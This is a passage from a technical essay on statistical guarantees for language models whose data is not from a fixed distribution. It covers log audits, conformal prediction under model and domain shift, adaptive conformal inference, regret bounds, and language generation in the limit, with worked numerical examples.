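The bounds depend on the response rate m/n, where m of the n people in the sample change their behaviour because of the model. If 200 of 1,000 equally active users change what they send, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average loss over all users' prompts can change by at most 0.2. If 800 do, the limit is 0.8. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate it with German labour market records, where the bound on the generalization gap grows as job centres assign more people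 to job training based on a model's predictions. They also show that retraining on a sample that has already reacted to the model can improve the guarantee.

Their assumptions limit what the bounds can offer for language models:

- The first sample must consist of i.i.d. draws from the initial population. A random sample of a service's users could meet this condition, but a web corpus is not a sample of prompts.
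- The transition map must be Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the model can cause at most a proportionally small change in the distribution. This might fail if a slightly better model suddenly becomes useful for a new task and attracts many new users.
- The data and the parameters must lie within fixed limits, and every distribution must have a single best model. Neural networks don't satisfy the second of these requirements, because exchanging two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs.

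The response rate is also harder to observe for chatbots than for navigation. A navigation company can see when a driver leaves a planned route, but a chatbot provider can't see what a user would have typed for the previous model. The provider could estimate the difference by randomly assigning users to the old or new model and comparing the two groups' prompts. Such an experiment would measure the reaction to only one model over a few weeks, and the next release would require another.

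## Which guarantees need no fixed distribution?

Random audits, conformal prediction, online learning and language generation in the limit need no fixed training distribution. Each relies on some other assumption, and none guarantees a low error rate on all future prompts. The performative bounds let the distribution change after release, but they still start from i.i.d. draws. The token-level martingale bounds still assume a true probability for every next token.

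### Random audits of a log

Suppose a provider has stored the 50 million prompts that users sent last month and wants to know how often its current model answers them wrongly. It draws 10,000 of the prompts at random, runs the model on them and has people grade the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 percent confidence,

error rate on the log ≤ error rate in the sample + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 · 10,000) )

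The square root is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the model errs on 4 percent of the sample, its error rate on the whole log is at most about 5.2 percent. As with held-out documents, there is no complexity penalty. The size of the log doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of the same size would be enough for a log of 50 billion prompts.

As in the finite-population theorem, only the draw is random, so copied or hostile prompts in the log do not affect the guarantee. The audit is valid even if the model trained on the log, though memorised answers would make the result a poor guide to how the model performs on other prompts. The provider needs only a complete list of the prompts and a way to pick from it at random.

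Grading is the most laborious part of the audit, and more sampling can't correct grading errors. If the graders wrongly accept 2 percent of the answers, the true error rate is up to two percentage points higher than the audit's estimate.

The penalty is larger for rare kinds of prompt. If 1 percent of the prompts concern medicines, the sample contains about 100 of them, and the penalty for them is 12 points. The provider could reduce it to 1.2 points by drawing 10,000 medical prompts separately. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If none of the 10,000 answers is dangerous, an exact calculation puts an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the share of dangerous answers, which could still be 15,000 answers across the log.

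Like the insurer's test of its claims handlers' requests, the audit covers only the month it sampled.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next prompt. It returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90 percent. This probability is called the coverage.

The method needs a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y seems wrong for prompt x. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y. It also needs n calibration examples, which are prompts with known correct answers that played no part in training. If α is the permitted miss rate, the steps are:

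- Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration prompt and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
- Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let the threshold q be the k-th score in the list.
- For a new prompt x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The guarantee follows from the rank of the new score, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. If we sort all n + 1 scores together and break ties at random, the score of the new correct answer is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. The set contains the correct answer whenever that score lands in one of the first k places, so

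P(correct answer in the set) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90, and the new score has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 lowest.

The argument requires only exchangeability, so nobody has to specify a distribution. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that the guarantee holds even if the model is extremely poor and the sample is small. The sets are large in those cases. With eight calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every possible answer.

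Coverage is an average over prompts. If 10 percent of the questions are hard, the sets could contain the correct answer for only 45 percent of the hard questions and 95 percent of the rest, and coverage would still be 90 percent.

With language models, exchangeability can fail even when neither the trained model nor the distribution of questions changes. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a target coverage of 90 percent. When calibration and deployment used the same settings, mean coverage was 90.2 percent. When they kept the deployment settings but calibrated with other sampling temperatures or other ways of rounding the model's parameters, mean coverage fell to 63.9 percent, and the worst value was 50.8 percent.

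Lowering a model's temperature can remove the correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B is correct. With a threshold of 0.75, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.25, so it contains A and B. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the set then contains only A. Exchangeability must therefore hold for the scores, which depend on the model's settings as well as on the prompts.

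The effect varied between models and benchmarks, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. A provider that expects to change settings can calibrate separately for each one and use the highest of the resulting thresholds. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves coverage under every calibrated setting, but it makes the sets larger.

### When the examples are not exchangeable

Prompts can differ between calibration and deployment too. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on one subject from the MMLU benchmark and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90 percent target, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs.

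Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the prompts. It weights each calibration example by the ratio of its prompt's probability in deployment to its probability in calibration. The threshold is the score below which 90 percent of the weight lies, with the new prompt's weight assigned to an infinitely high score. If medical questions make up 10 percent of 1,000 calibration examples and 50 percent of deployment prompts, each medical example gets a weight of 5 and every other example 0.56. By the formula for documents repeated unequally, the weighted examples are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones.

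This restores the guarantee if the ratios are correct and the correct answers depend on the prompts in the same way as before. For long prompts, nobody knows the ratios. Lin and colleagues therefore estimate them by training a classifier on prompt embeddings to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. To prevent one unusual prompt from making the set include everything, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, but the sets were modestly larger. The method also needs a batch of deployment prompts, though not their answers.

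*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits the loss of coverage without assuming a particular kind of change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ)

Here Z is the list of all calibration examples followed by the new example, and Zⁱ is the same list with example i and the new example swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two lists' distributions. The analyst chooses the weights in advance, and w̃ᵢ is example i's weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights.

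For example, suppose half of a large calibration set is recent, with a distance of 0.02 for each example, and half is old, with a distance of 0.2. With equal weights and a target of 90 percent, the guaranteed coverage is about 79 percent. Giving the old examples no weight raises it to 88 percent. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and unequal weights don't lower the guaranteed coverage. But we can't use the bound to certify a deployed model, because the distances depend on the unknown correct answers to future prompts.

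Gibbs and Candès avoid assumptions about the data altogether by adjusting the sets as answers become known. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed miss rate α with a value α_t that changes after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set in round t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. They use a step size γ of 0.005. With a target miss rate of 10 percent, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge the next set. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

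If α_t falls below zero, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. Since α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, hits and misses must nearly balance in the long run. After T rounds,

| miss rate − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (T · γ)

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. The bound holds for every sequence, even one an adversary designed to cause misses.

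The method needs the correct answer after every round, but a chatbot provider often never learns whether an answer was correct. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, where the next day's trading reveals the answer. They compared it with a version that also recalculated its threshold every day from recent prices but kept α fixed. The fixed-α version failed badly for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its target.

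*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream. A useless method could satisfy it by returning every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth.

### Regret on an arbitrary sequence

Adaptive conformal inference belongs to online learning, the study of predictions made one at a time on a sequence that need not follow any distribution. Suppose a provider has N versions of a model and picks one to answer each prompt. After each prompt, the provider learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that each version would have had on it. The regret after T prompts is the provider's total loss minus the lowest total loss that any single version would have had on those prompts.

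The Hedge algorithm, which *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) describes under the name exponential-weighted average, gives each version a weight of exp(−η · its total loss so far). It picks a version at random in proportion to these weights. With a suitable learning rate η,

expected regret ≤ √( T · ln N / 2 )

for every sequence of losses. For a million rounds and 1,000 versions, the bound is about 1,860, or roughly 0.002 per round. If the best version errs on 10 percent of the prompts, the provider's expected error rate is at most 10.2 percent.

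The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. If the provider's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies the sum by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). The final sum is at least the best version's weight, exp(−η · its total loss). Together, these two limits imply that the regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8, and setting η to √(8 ln N/T) gives the bound.

In principle, the versions could be all possible models with compressed files of 500,000 bits. Then ln N is 346,574, and the bound is 0.147 per round over 8 million rounds. This equals the compression penalty for 8 million documents but requires no i.i.d. assumption. In practice, though, nobody could keep track of 2^500,000 models.

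Even with 1,000 versions, the provider would have to grade a billion answers over a million rounds, one per version per round. If it sees only the loss of the version it used, the standard bound on how far its total loss can exceed the best version's is about √(2TN ln N), where T is the number of rounds and N the number of versions. That is about 0.12 per round, so if the best version had a 10 percent error rate, the bound would guarantee only that the provider's error rate is at most about 22 percent.

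An algorithm can also have low regret and still err often, because regret measures it only against the best version. If all 1,000 versions err on at least 60 percent of the prompts, an algorithm with low regret could have an error rate of 60 percent. The bound also allows errors during learning. Over the first 1,000 rounds, even an algorithm tuned for that length could have a regret of up to 59, which might be unacceptable if the prompts ask about drug doses. And if users react to the versions they get, the bound compares the versions on the prompts users sent, not on those they would have sent if they had always gotten the best version.

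### From online learning back to i.i.d. data

*Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) points out that the online setting has no notion of generalization. A regret bound describes the sequence that occurred. To get a claim about new data, analysts use online-to-batch conversion, which *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015) sketches. They feed a sample to an online algorithm one example at a time. The algorithm chooses a predictor h_t before it sees example t, so if the examples are i.i.d., the expected loss of h_t on that example equals its risk. Low regret then means that the predictors have low risk on average. If the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses, the analyst can combine them into one predictor:

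expected risk of the average predictor ≤ lowest risk in the class + regret / T

*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) gives this statement. With the numbers used for Hedge, the expected excess risk is at most about 0.002. *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022) gives a version that holds with high probability. It adds a term for random variation in the sample, which raises the bound to about 0.007 at 95 percent confidence. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so averaging the parameters has no such guarantee. Picking one of the T predictors at random gives the same bound on expected risk without requiring convexity.

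The conversion needs the i.i.d. assumption because it uses the loss on example t to estimate the loss on a new example. Suppose the first million prompts are all in English. Hedge soon gives the most weight to the version that is best in English, and its regret is low. If the next million are in Hindi, that version might fail on all of them. The regret bound for the first million rounds still holds, but the conversion can't be used to bound the loss on the second million.

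### Language generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the task of producing valid new text without using probabilities. A language is an infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all programs that run without errors. An adversary picks a target language K from a countable, possibly infinite, list of candidates. It then reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each one, the algorithm outputs a string and gets no feedback on it. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet been revealed.

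Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had earlier shown that identifying K, which means eventually naming the right language and sticking to it, is impossible for many lists.

The algorithm can succeed without identifying K because it can generate from a smaller language contained in K. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm works through a list of candidate languages. From those it has reached, it keeps a chain of candidates that contain every string seen so far, each a subset of the one before, and generates from the last one. Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and K is the even numbers. After seeing 4, 8 and 12, the algorithm outputs other multiples of 4, which are all even. If the adversary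 then shows 6, the algorithm drops the multiples of 4 and generates even numbers. In general, K eventually joins the chain permanently, and every candidate after it in the chain is a subset of K, so from then on the algorithm generates only valid strings.

Instead of a fixed distribution, the theorem assumes that K is on the list and that every example is valid. Web text violates the second assumption if K is meant to contain only true statements. The algorithm eventually stops making mistakes, but for infinite lists the theorem gives no bound on when this happens, and nobody can tell whether it has happened yet.

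Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of different examples is enough, whatever their order. If two candidates share exactly ten strings, eleven different examples suffice, because at least one example must belong to only one candidate.

### Validity and breadth

An algorithm that retreats to ever smaller languages may eventually produce only a narrow part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a generator can be valid and have breadth, meaning that it can produce every string in K that it has not yet seen. They study both the adversarial setting and a statistical one, where the examples are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings in K.

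In both settings, they prove that validity and breadth can't both be achieved on any list where identification is impossible. Their proof covers every generator for which a program can decide whether the generator could ever output a given string. This includes all generators that write one token at a time, as language models do. A valid generator with breadth would produce exactly the unseen strings of K. A program could then identify K by comparing what the generator can produce with each candidate on more and more strings, but the earlier results rule this out. Later work extended the impossibility to generators whose possible outputs a program can't decide.

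A fixed distribution therefore doesn't remove the conflict, though it does make validity alone easier to achieve. In the statistical setting, the probability that the generator can still produce an invalid or already seen string falls exponentially with the number of examples. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

Under these strict definitions, an ordinary language model has full breadth but is invalid, because it gives every token some probability and so could write any string. Removing improbable tokens makes invalid strings rarer but may also exclude valid ones.

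A less strict measure of breadth is the share of K that the generator eventually produces. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in earlier work that if we rank the strings of K by importance, a valid generator can always cover half of them in the long run. It cannot guarantee more, because the generator and the adversary each produce one string per step, and the adversary can take about half of the strings first. If the generator produced ten strings per step, the limit would be 10/11, or about 91 percent.

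Such an average can hide large gaps. Suppose a generator produces every whole number except, for each k, those from 2^k to 2^k + k. The missing share tends to zero, but the gaps grow without limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) proves that for some lists, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions of K almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei's follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), shows that when strings lie along a line, the largest share a generator can guarantee in every large region depends on the list and can be any number from 0 to 1/2. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for some lists no amount of invalid output would allow more breadth.

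Negative examples, which are strings labelled as not belonging to K, remove the conflict between validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator given positive and negative examples can achieve both properties for every countable list. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining can supply negative examples, since it marks some outputs as wrong. The theorem assumes that every label is correct, but human feedback is often incorrect.
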